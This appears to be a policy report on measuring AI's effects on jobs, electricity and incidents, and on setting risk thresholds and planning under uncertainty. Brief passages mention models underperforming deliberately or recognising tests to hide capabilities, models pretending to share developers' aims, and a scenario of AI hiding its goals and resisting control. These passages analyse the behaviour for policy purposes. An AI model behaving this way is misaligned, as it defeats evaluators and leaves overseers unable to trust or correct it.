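| Data | Payroll records from the company ADP, 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, to June 2026 | The government's Current Population Survey of households, to August 2026 |
| Group | Workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI | Graduates aged 22–25 who are no longer studying |
| Comparison | Workers of the same age in less exposed occupations | Graduates aged 30–49, and young people without a degree |
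| Finding | Employment 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace | Unemployment of 7.3% in summer 2026, against 6.3% to 7.8% in earlier summers; no significant rise relative to either group |

Both findings can be true. If 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten of the first group become nurses or electricians, the totals become 90 and 110. Exposed employment is then 18% below the other group's, though nobody is unemployed. Similarly, in the real data, exposed employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 and less exposed employment grew by about 10%, while total employment in the age group fell by about 2%. The 19% is the gap between the two kinds of work, not the share of young people out of a job.

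According to Infobae, Fairlie and Wu give a related explanation: payroll data count jobs, while unemployment also depends on how many people want them.

The household survey's sample is much smaller than ADP's, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* points out, which makes it hard to study narrow age groups by exposure to AI. Its response rate has also declined over the past decade, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). A finding of "no significant rise" therefore doesn't rule out a modest one. Fairlie and Wu avoided a seasonal distortion by comparing summers only with summers, since graduate unemployment runs nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year. They add that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces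 used enough AI for an effect to show.

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a larger official survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13% in the payroll data and 2% in the official data, with an interval that included zero in the official data. Allowing for how many graduates each occupation employs roughly halves their main estimate. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that graduates from 2022 onward took longer to find exposed jobs, but that the deterioration began months before ChatGPT came out.

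A third source supports the payroll finding. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that match employers with employees, so its results don't depend on which firms are ADP customers. In the most exposed fifth of industries and states, early-career employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. But the paper also finds some evidence of shifts that began around the pandemic, and it attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest-rate shocks.

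Employment is probably weakening for young people in occupations exposed to AI, but the size of the change is uncertain, and how much of it AI caused is still unresolved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. A government that tracked only the unemployment rate would have missed the change.

### Electricity and the limits of a meter

The United States has no compulsory national survey of data centres' electricity use, although every data centre has a meter. In March the EIA (2026), the federal agency for energy statistics, launched three voluntary pilot studies. It identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, and planned to ask each for the energy use of at least one site. One site per company can't give a regional total, so the pilots mainly test whether the questions work.

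Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) announced in April that the EIA planned a compulsory survey. In a letter, the agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, described the pilots as a necessary step towards it and promised a second round in at least three more states. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, cites a report in Wired that both rounds would finish by late September. The next steps are to draft the national survey and then seek public comment.

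Since 2024, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database. That is enough power for about 390 H100s and their servers, so the requirement covers every site large enough to matter for frontier training. Operators report energy and water use, among other things, but they don't have to say how much of the electricity goes to AI.

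The American pilots may get closer to separating AI's electricity use from other uses, because they ask about the type of data centre and its servers. Suppose a cloud site uses 400 gigawatt-hours a year, of which 250 go to racks of AI chips. AI's use could be below 250, because some of those chips render films or run scientific simulations. It could also be above 250, because ordinary servers store the training data and run the programs that AI agents operate. Electricity supplied to AI-chip racks would still be a decent proxy that an operator can meter. A landlord who rents out space, however, knows how much power each tenant draws but cannot tell what the tenant runs.

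The EIA also asks about on-site generation. Utility sales figures leave out power from a site's own gas turbines, so without this question a site could grow while its recorded consumption stayed flat. In the leading clusters, compute has grown faster than electricity use, so growth in electricity use is not a direct measure of growth in compute.

### Incidents and what happens after release

Because AI incident databases rely on public reports, they record a case only if someone notices the harm, connects it to AI and makes it public. A job applicant rejected by a screening program will seldom notice the harm and connect it to AI. The legal duties to report incidents fill part of this gap, mostly for frontier developers.

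A count of incidents also needs a denominator. If a database records 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, while use of AI quadruples, the rate of recorded incidents per use has halved. Other companies hold the figures on use. A cloud host knows which customers run a model and how heavily, and the maker of an application knows what people do with it. Stein and colleagues want governments to link these records to incidents. If a few screening programs serve thousands of employers, fifty separate complaints of bias may have a single cause, and nobody will find that cause unless each complaint names the model.

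Collecting and publishing these statistics is difficult because people type private matters into chatbots, companies treat their customer lists as secrets, and a detailed catalogue of misuse could help criminals. Use of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is even harder to measure because people can run them on their own machines, where no host keeps a central log.

Stein and colleagues point to arrangements that already work elsewhere. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. They suggest starting cheaply by having officials search public channels for cases of harm. Later steps could include an ombudsman for citizens' complaints and a shared record of cases from sector regulators.

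### Keeping records that somebody can use in ten years

Definitions are the first thing to preserve, and the exact wording of a question belongs in the file next to every figure it produced. One note in Bonney and colleagues' 2026 summary, for example, still defines current AI use as use "in producing goods or services", months after the Bureau dropped that wording. An analyst in 2036 who found only that note would put the resulting break in the data series in the wrong place or miss it.

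The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sorts occupations into four levels of exposure, based partly on observed AI use. Because that use will change, the Bureau should keep every edition of the list and calculate at least one long series using a fixed edition.

*Identifiers* are permanent numbers for businesses, data-centre sites and model versions. With them, an analyst can check whether the firms that adopted AI in 2025 hired fewer graduates in 2026, instead of comparing two national averages. A site number would link a monthly chip shipment report to an electricity reading. Official employment records have a large gap because the early figures from employers are broken down by industry, not by type of work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets*. Private records are also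 incomplete, with job titles missing for roughly 30% of the ADP sample.

Agencies also need to archive the individual answers, because percentages alone can't be recalculated when a method improves. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe improving how they process the payroll data. The raw pattern remained, but estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. They were able to discover this because they had the underlying records.

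Each revision should then be published with a date and a reason. The headline gap for young workers was 13% in 2025 and 19% in 2026, but the first figure came from a regression and the second from a simpler comparison. The simpler comparison gives 15% for July 2025, so the gap widened by four points in a year. A minister who compared the two headline figures would think it had widened by six.

Confidentiality is harder to protect in AI than in most industries because only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a region has two data centres with different owners and an agency publishes their combined electricity use, each owner can subtract its own use and learn its rival's. Statistical offices normally suppress such figures, but doing so for AI would hide many of the numbers most needed for monitoring. The agency can instead publish broad ranges and let vetted analysts inside government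 work with the exact values.

It should also promise companies that enforcement staff won't see their answers, so that they answer candidly. Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality has put commercial interests in conflict with public safety in other industries, so the law should specify in advance which dangers oblige a statistician to break that promise.

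## Setting thresholds when the measurement may be wrong

A *trigger* is the value of an indicator at which an agreed action starts, such as a score on a hacking test above which electricity companies must strengthen their defences. Test scores, compute estimates and survey results can all be wrong, so any trigger will sometimes miss a danger and sometimes raise a false alarm. If officials lower the score that counts as dangerous, they will miss fewer dangerous models but restrict more harmless ones. The right trigger depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

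### When to act on doubtful evidence

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avoid. A government that acts pays C whether or not the danger is real. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, so the rule is:

act if p > C / L

If acting costs £100 million and would avoid a loss of £5 billion, the ratio of cost to loss (C / L) is 2%. The government should act if it thinks the danger is more than 2% likely.

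Now suppose a test detects a dangerous AI capability in 80% of the models that have it, and raises a false alarm for 10% of the models that don't. Before the test, officials think that 10% of models like this one have the capability. That starting estimate is the *prior*. Out of 1,000 such models, the test would give these results:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 80 | 90 | 170 |
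| Negative result | 20 | 810 | 830 |

After a positive result, the probability of danger is 80 / 170, or about 47%. After a negative result, it is 20 / 830, or about 2.4%. If the loss is 50 times the cost, as in the £5 billion example, the threshold for acting is 2%. Both probabilities are above it, so the government should act even after a negative result.

With these error rates, the test result can change the decision only if the loss is between about 2.1 and 41.5 times the cost of acting. Below that range, acting isn't worthwhile even after a positive result, and above it, acting is worthwhile even after a negative one.

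A second negative result would lower the probability to about 0.5% if the second test's errors were independent of the first's, and the government could then stand down. But if the model scored badly because it recognised the first test, it will probably recognise the second one too, and the probability will stay near 2.4%.

### What the rule leaves out

The biggest problem is that nobody agrees on the inputs. In the example, the decision after a negative result changes if the prior is below 8.4%. No expert can reliably tell a prior of 8% from one of 10% for a kind of AI that has never existed.

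*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to supply such numbers. For each type of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that criminals would do without AI. It estimates that public access to a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. This figure scales with an estimate of global cybercrime damage that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves and assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If defensive use of AI cancelled three-quarters of the extra harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would drop to about $31 billion.

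They are confident only that the harm would exceed $1 billion, which holds across their whole range for cybercrime damage. That may be enough, because people who disagree about the inputs can still agree on a decision if every plausible value leads to the same one. However, applying the rule also requires knowing the cost of acting, including what law-abiding users would lose if a government restricted the model.

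Anterola and colleagues could not produce a figure for biological weapons. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there is no record from which to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the casualties. Experts can give their opinions, but there is no record to check them against.

The rule also assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If acting prevents only half, the required probability doubles to 4%, and the negative result in the example no longer justifies action. The rule treats a loss that a country could never recover from like any other large loss, although most people would pay more than the expected value to avoid one. It also compares acting now with never acting, but a government can often wait and decide later.

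### How far below the danger point a trigger must be

*Lead time* is the time from a change in the world to a working government response. If a measured quantity doubles every d months and the lead time is T months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before the response is ready. The trigger therefore has to be set at the danger point divided by that factor.

Over an 18-month lead time, a quantity that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold. The table applies these growth rates to a hypothetical case in which models become dangerous once they can complete some kind of 100-hour task.

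| Doubling time | Lead time | Growth before the response is ready | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 18 months | 23x | 4.4 hours |
| 7 months | 18 months | 6x | 17 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2.8x | 35 hours |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1.8x | 55 hours |

If officials assume the wrong doubling time, their response may be ready too late or too early. If they assume seven months and set the trigger at 17 hours, but the true figure is four months, models will reach 100 hours about ten months after the trigger and the response will be nearly eight months late. If they assume four months and the true figure is seven, the response will be ready more than a year early, so they will have spent the money too soon but the defences will be in place.

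Measurement error lowers the trigger further. METR's time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two, and if the true value may be double the measured one, the trigger in the first row has to drop to 2.2 hours. Infrequent testing also lowers the trigger. If officials test only every six months, a model could pass the trigger just after a test, which raises the effective lead time to 24 months and lowers the trigger to 1.6 hours.

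Responding faster helps more than measuring better. In the four-month case, cutting the lead time from 18 months to six raises the trigger eightfold, while removing a twofold measurement error only doubles it.

Frontier models may already have passed a trigger this low. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks in February 2026. If 100-hour software tasks were the danger point and horizons doubled every four months, an 18-month response should have started before Anthropic released that model. A trigger based on training compute has another problem, because the danger point falls as algorithms improve.

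### If-then commitments

A government or company can shorten its lead time by deciding in advance what it will do. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises to have particular safeguards ready if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability, and to delay the model's development or release until those safeguards are ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023.

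His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model could release it only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting that help. The developer would also have to store the model's weights securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it couldn't do both, it should not release or even keep the model.

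People can accept this promise whether they expect such a model next year or never, since the sceptics expect the promise to require little beyond some testing. It also gives test designers something definite to test for and security teams a deadline.

In the ideal test, novices would try to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can allow this. According to Karnofsky, most testers instead use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these would probably be little help in making a weapon, but one that does well may or may not be much help. He therefore proposes a "buffer", in which the safeguards start when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. The lead-time calculation gives an idea of how large the buffer should be.

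Easy tests stop providing reassurance once models do well on them. Anterola and colleagues report that this has happened with long written questions about biological threats. Anthropic runs trials of how much a model helps people write protocols, and set its threshold for concern at a twofold improvement in scores. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, while Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so 1.97 is weak evidence that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold.

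A company can also rewrite its own promise. *Silent Revision* (2026) documents early wording in which Anthropic committed to pausing development or delaying release whenever its ability to build bigger models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In a later text, the company promises delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is arguably more honest about what a company will do under competition, but it means a rival's progress can end the commitment to delay.

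An if-then commitment can also lose its force once its condition is met. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines tripwires that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done or nearly done these things, and that companies should therefore pause. The argument is weaker because its author chose the tripwires after the events. People may also have learned that some of these behaviours are less dangerous than they would have guessed in 2020. But outsiders find it hard to distinguish learning from lowering the standard, which is a reason to write down in advance what evidence would justify changing a tripwire.

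*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem that better wording can't solve, which is that a developer's threshold triggers only the developer's own measures. If a dangerous model escapes or is stolen, a government has to act, but the developer's policy doesn't specify which agency would do so or under what authority.

### How developers' thresholds differ

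The leading companies take different approaches to thresholds. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version had described the danger but left the threshold undecided, and the new one dropped it. Google DeepMind has a threshold that depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", which depend on what a model can do.

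Two models from April 2026 show the practical effect. Testers gave both a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so its policy did not require precautions in response to the model's cyber capability, though it may have taken some anyway.

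Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that extra safeguards start once the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate on this test is above zero. They want to stop a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but under this rule one success is always enough. It proves that the rate isn't zero, so the lower end of the exact interval is above zero however many runs there were. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger the safeguards in 40% of ten-run tests and 92% of fifty-run tests. Anterola and colleagues rightly want testers to fix the number of runs beforehand, but that number then largely determines how strict the rule is.

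The companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's requires progress to double, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. OpenAI's requires progress at five times its 2024 speed for "several months". Google DeepMind's requires progress to accelerate "substantially", without giving a number. Anterola and colleagues show that the two numerical thresholds can be equivalent:

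extra progress = (speed-up − 1) × duration in years

Progress at twice the usual rate for a year gives (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year of progress. Progress at five times the usual rate gives the same extra year in three months, since (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1. The proposed common threshold is therefore a fivefold speed-up lasting at least three months.

But the two are equivalent only for those durations. If the pace of progress tripled for a year, models would gain two extra years of progress without setting off the fivefold trigger. Anterola and colleagues applied their rule to Mythos Preview and found that Anthropic's models had improved 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend over 134 days. If that pace continued, the models would gain an extra year of progress in about seven months without triggering the rule.

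Anthropic's doubling threshold is more sensitive but harder to apply. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up inside the company is too uncertain to show whether progress has doubled.

Outsiders also struggle to check how a company applied its own threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which none of the companies' reports on their chemical and biological tests met every criterion on a standard reporting list.

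### Experiments on cooperation with an uncertain threshold

Companies and countries are more willing to hold back if they expect others to do the same. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how well people cooperate when they don't know where a catastrophe begins. They had climate change in mind but did not mention it to the participants.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Only 100 cheap chips were available to each group, so it had to buy at least 50 expensive ones to avoid the loss. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but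 neither was binding.

| What the players knew | Average chips per group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 | 9 groups were certain to lose; 1 had a 7% chance of escape |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 7 groups were certain to lose; 3 had a 9–20% chance of escape |

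Players cooperated just as well without knowing the size of the loss, but cooperation broke down when the threshold was uncertain. Players who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, about 16 chips each, but then bought only about half of that.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range in which the threshold could fall. Their theory predicts a sharp dividing line at a width of about 15.8 chips. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and pays back €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1 / R. Buying it is worthwhile for a selfish player only if 15 / R is at least 0.95, so R must be at most 15.8.

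The results fit this prediction well. When the range was 145 to 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escape. When it was 140 to 160, every group was certain to lose. The outcomes for the known threshold and the widest range are the same as in the 2012 paper. They may come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a replication.

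The range never changed in these games, but real warnings tend to improve with time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. The groups had to pay enough into a fund to avoid losing 90% of their remaining money. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90% of them paid enough. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30% paid at least $120. That share was 40% when a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $84–156, and 70% when the warning narrowed it to $108–132.

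With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70% and 30% was not statistically significant, but the narrow warning significantly raised payments in the second half of the game. Even with that warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

### How far the experiments apply to AI

Mengesha and colleagues apply the lesson to AI, where disagreement about whether a model has crossed a threshold could block joint action. Cooperation may well be harder there than in the laboratory. The students knew the range and that every value in it was equally likely. Nobody knows this for AI, and *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players knew neither the threshold nor its probability distribution. The students also gained nothing from being ahead of each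 other, while an AI company that keeps going when others pause may win their customers. And for some dangers, safety depends less on the total effort than on the least careful developer, because one stolen or badly guarded model could be enough to cause the harm.

But the dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. With a range of 100 chips, a loss of €95 per player would have made it worthwhile to pay for complete safety. Governments that believe an AI catastrophe could cost far more than preventing it might therefore cooperate despite a very uncertain threshold. The experiment's reassuring result about uncertain losses is less helpful for AI, because every player agreed that there would be a loss of at least €10, whereas some of the parties in AI don't believe there would be any.

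The frontier developers are also few, and governments can punish them, whereas the students could not punish anyone. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest supplementing the fear of catastrophe with penalties, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries that did not join. A legal threshold can be exact even when the real danger point is unknown. If every developer loses access to a major market once its model completes a specified attack without specified safeguards, each knows where the penalty begins, provided they all accept the test. A common measurement procedure is therefore valuable even if its threshold is partly arbitrary.

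### Act early or wait for better evidence?

The main argument for acting early is that responses take time. If a response takes 18 months and begins only when tests clearly show that a model is dangerous, it will come 18 months too late. Waiting for harm is riskier still, because the first unmistakable evidence could be the catastrophe the policy was meant to prevent. Negative test results are also less reassuring than they look, because weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance can hide what a model can do. If a missed danger would do many times more harm than acting unnecessarily, a government should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

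The case for waiting is better than the simple rule suggests. Take the model that tested negative and has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, with a loss 50 times the cost of acting. Suppose that a perfect, free test will arrive in six months. If the government waits for it, it will pay C only if the danger proves real. The risk is that the harm will come in the months by which waiting delays the response. Let q be the probability of that if the danger is real. The expected cost of waiting is then:

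0.024 × [(1 − q) × C + q × 50C]

Acting now means a loss of C. Waiting has a lower expected loss unless q is above about 83%. So a government that can expect a much better test soon should usually wait after the negative result, even though under the simple rule it would act. After the positive result, when the chance of danger is 47%, waiting has a lower expected loss only if q is below about 2.3%.

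Acting early can also target the wrong danger or take away a tool that defenders need. Criminals can use a model to find security flaws, but so can the people who repair those flaws. Repeated false alarms may make companies and ministers ignore the next warning.

The case for waiting therefore depends largely on whether it will produce better evidence. Testers can learn more about hacking within months by building harder simulated networks, but for biological weapons they may wait years and still have little except expert opinion. The calculation favors waiting because it assumes a perfect test. A new test with the same blind spot as the old one would give the government no reason to delay.

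The two camps also agree in part. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, reports that prominent advocates of evidence-based policy want a plan that sets out responses to possible conditions, such as specific AI capabilities or proven harms. It points out that such a plan closely resembles if-then commitments.

A government can also act in stages, because the rule applies separately to each action. If drafting an emergency order and agreeing who would issue it costs a thousandth of the loss it would help to avoid, it is worth doing once the danger is more than 0.1% likely. A ban on releasing a model costs far more and needs stronger evidence. Officials should therefore start early on preparations that are cheap but take a long time, and hold back expensive restrictions until a model reaches a trigger chosen in advance. A minister can cite a finished plan as a reason not to use it, so the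 plan should name the result that would put it into effect and the official who would have to explain a decision to ignore that result.

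## Planning methods that do not depend on one forecast

A trigger is useful only against a danger that somebody foresaw, so officials have to choose which dangers to prepare for before they can write triggers. Most governments do this with a risk register, a list that scores each danger by its likelihood and impact. This requires at least a rough probability for every danger on the list, which nobody has for most AI risks. Other planning methods don't need agreed probabilities, though they have drawbacks too.

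### Britain's risk register and its time limit

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 95 risks, including eight that link several others, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible, and score it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. A likelihood of 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. A future pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

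The likelihood is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. Officials now use two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. The period used to be two years for every risk, and Mengesha and colleagues still give that as the limit. An older description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), also generally required a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year.

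Using two different periods also makes it harder to compare risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes malicious and non-malicious scores as comparable and plots them on one chart. Suppose an accident and an attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any year. Over five years, the accident's chance is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, which scores 4. Over two years, the attack's chance is 4%, which scores 3. The accident looks more likely on the chart, although the two are equally likely in any year.

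For AI, the bigger problem is that a short assessment period leaves out threats that are further away. If no model could take down a power grid on its own before 2029, a two-year assessment made in July 2026 would put the chance of such an attack at zero. Officials update the assessment on a rolling basis, so they would first include the attack in 2027. But they could never include it more than two years before it became possible, so a defence that takes three years to build would be late even if every official did their job.

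### Where AI fits in

Tech Monitor reported that AI first appeared in the register in 2023. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, so it assesses it mainly in the Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025. In that analysis, the government says probabilistic methods are less suited to long-lasting, interconnected risks, and it gives no likelihood scores. For each risk, officials reviewed the evidence, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risk might worsen others.

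The AI entry covers bias, fraud, cyberattacks, job losses and disinformation. According to the entry, easier access to AI is likely to help less skilled attackers in the short term. It lists the scale of job losses and a possible arms race between states as longer-term uncertainties.

One of its figures shows how quickly such an entry goes out of date. The figure, taken from a 2023 government review, is that the compute used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, or grows 8- to 16-fold a year. But the performance of the leading computing clusters doubled only about every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Developers can make up some of the difference by training for longer on the same chips, but not enough to sustain a gap that size. The government plans to replace the whole analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

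Classing AI as a chronic risk also leaves no obvious place for sudden AI accidents. If a model escaped its developer's control, that would be an acute event needing an emergency response. When an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control, the minister pointed to a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include it (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). But that register also lists each risk's likelihood and impact, according to another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, so the department still has to estimate a probability that nobody knows.

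According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials are reviewing the method and considering using several scenarios for each risk instead of one, with changes from 2027. Britain's pandemic scenario, which was based on influenza, is an example of what can go wrong with only one.

### Five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is an example of planning with several scenarios. The office built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts, who identified five factors that were both important and highly uncertain. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team removed combinations that made no sense, such as those with contradictory outcomes, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that were most varied and informative.

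For the June 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without dismissing many people. The six uncertainties are now AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The office rewrote all the scenarios and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth.

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Work | Security and control |
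|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks; progress slows after 2028 | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Defences generally keep pace with attacks |
| Open Frontier | Similar to Slow Burn, but freely available models nearly match the best | Considerable losses | Widespread misuse that defences struggle to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Can do most tasks of a remote worker | Some losses and many new jobs | Allies share standards and prevent most severe misuse |
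| Transformation Economy | Can do most tasks of a remote worker from 2029 | Large losses among cognitive workers | Systems are generally safe, but Britain depends more on the United States |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | Widespread losses | AI systems hide their goals and control critical systems |

Even Slow Burn assumes AI substantially more capable than today's. A score of 1 for capability means slow progress, so a department that used Slow Burn to plan for a world without much AI would be misreading it.

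The scenarios come without probabilities because, as the office rightly says, collecting more data does not settle the odds under deep uncertainty. The five scenarios also overlap, and the world could move from one into another, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. Because the scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new, a probability for Take-Off would be conditional on government inaction and of little use to a minister deciding whether to act.

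A department tests a policy in each scenario. For example, ordering a developer to withdraw a dangerous model could work in Augmented Growth, where allies share standards. It would fail in Open Frontier, where thousands of people may have downloaded a comparable model, and could well fail in Take-Off, where the developer is American and the model resists control. A single forecast of AI capability would not have shown that the policy's success depends less on how fast AI improves than on who holds the models.

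The five scenarios can't cover every possible future. The office acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI leads to more adoption, although law, cost or public distrust could keep very capable AI out of most workplaces. A department that tests a policy against all five scenarios may still be unprepared for that outcome. The scenarios also have no probabilities attached, so readers will supply their own, perhaps by treating the middle scenario as the official forecast.

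### Choosing a plan that holds up

Scenarios show where a plan might fail, but a minister still has to choose a plan. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a method called *robust decision making*. Planners who use it look for a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, instead of following the usual approach of looking for the plan that does best in the most likely one.

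Analysts first agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the available actions, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them. They then simulate each candidate plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the futures in which the most promising plan does badly and work out what those futures have in common. For example, a plan might fail whenever AI improves quickly and open models keep up. The analysts change the plan to address that weakness and repeat the process until the decision-makers can see which weaknesses remain and what it would take to remove them.

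The robust choice can differ from the one with the best expected value, as in this invented example. A government is considering three levels of preparation for AI emergencies. The table gives the total cost of each in billions of pounds, including spending and damage. The expected costs use the government's best guess, which is a 70% chance that AI progress slows, 25% that it continues and 5% that it takes off.

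| Plan | AI slows | AI continues | AI takes off | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 5 | 50 | 4.5 | 36 |
| Staged | 4 | 6 | 20 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Full | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12.1 | 11 |

*Regret* is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the future that occurs. If AI takes off, the minimal plan costs £50 billion and the full plan, which is the best in that case, costs £14 billion, so the minimal plan's regret is £36 billion. The minimal plan has the lowest expected cost, but the staged plan's expected cost is less than £1 billion higher, and its regret is never more than £6 billion.

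A small change in the assumed chance of a take-off can also reverse the expected-cost ranking. If that chance is above about 7.6%, and the other two futures keep the same odds relative to each other, the staged plan has the lower expected cost as well. An expert who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 10% would recommend different plans, and no evidence could show which of them is right. Both might accept the staged plan as reasonable insurance.

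Robust decision making still requires judgements about probability. If the analyst leaves out the take-off column, the minimal plan is best in every remaining future and has no regret. Someone who believes a take-off is impossible will object to including the column, and that objection is about probability. Robust decision making improves the argument by showing which belief affects the choice of plan, but it can't settle whether that belief is correct.

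The 2003 study applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. Fixed strategies tended to fail in some futures. A more robust strategy was to set near-term targets and relax them if they proved too expensive, so it depended on someone continuing to measure the results.

### Plans with switching points

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed the idea of a plan that changes with the evidence, using water management in the Dutch Rhine delta as their example. Every action eventually stops meeting its goal. A dyke, for example, fails once the water rises above a certain level. Planners know this level better than they know when the water will reach it, so they base the plan on the level.

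They then draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map. Each line is an action, and it ends where that action stops working. Stations show where the government can change to another line. The planners choose a first action that leaves good lines open, pick signposts to watch, and set triggers that leave enough time to prepare the next action.

Suppose a flood barrier will be inadequate after another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, the barrier will last 100 years and the government has 70 years to decide. If it rises by 10 millimetres a year, the government has 20 years. A government that measures the sea level can postpone the expensive decision while keeping it under review.

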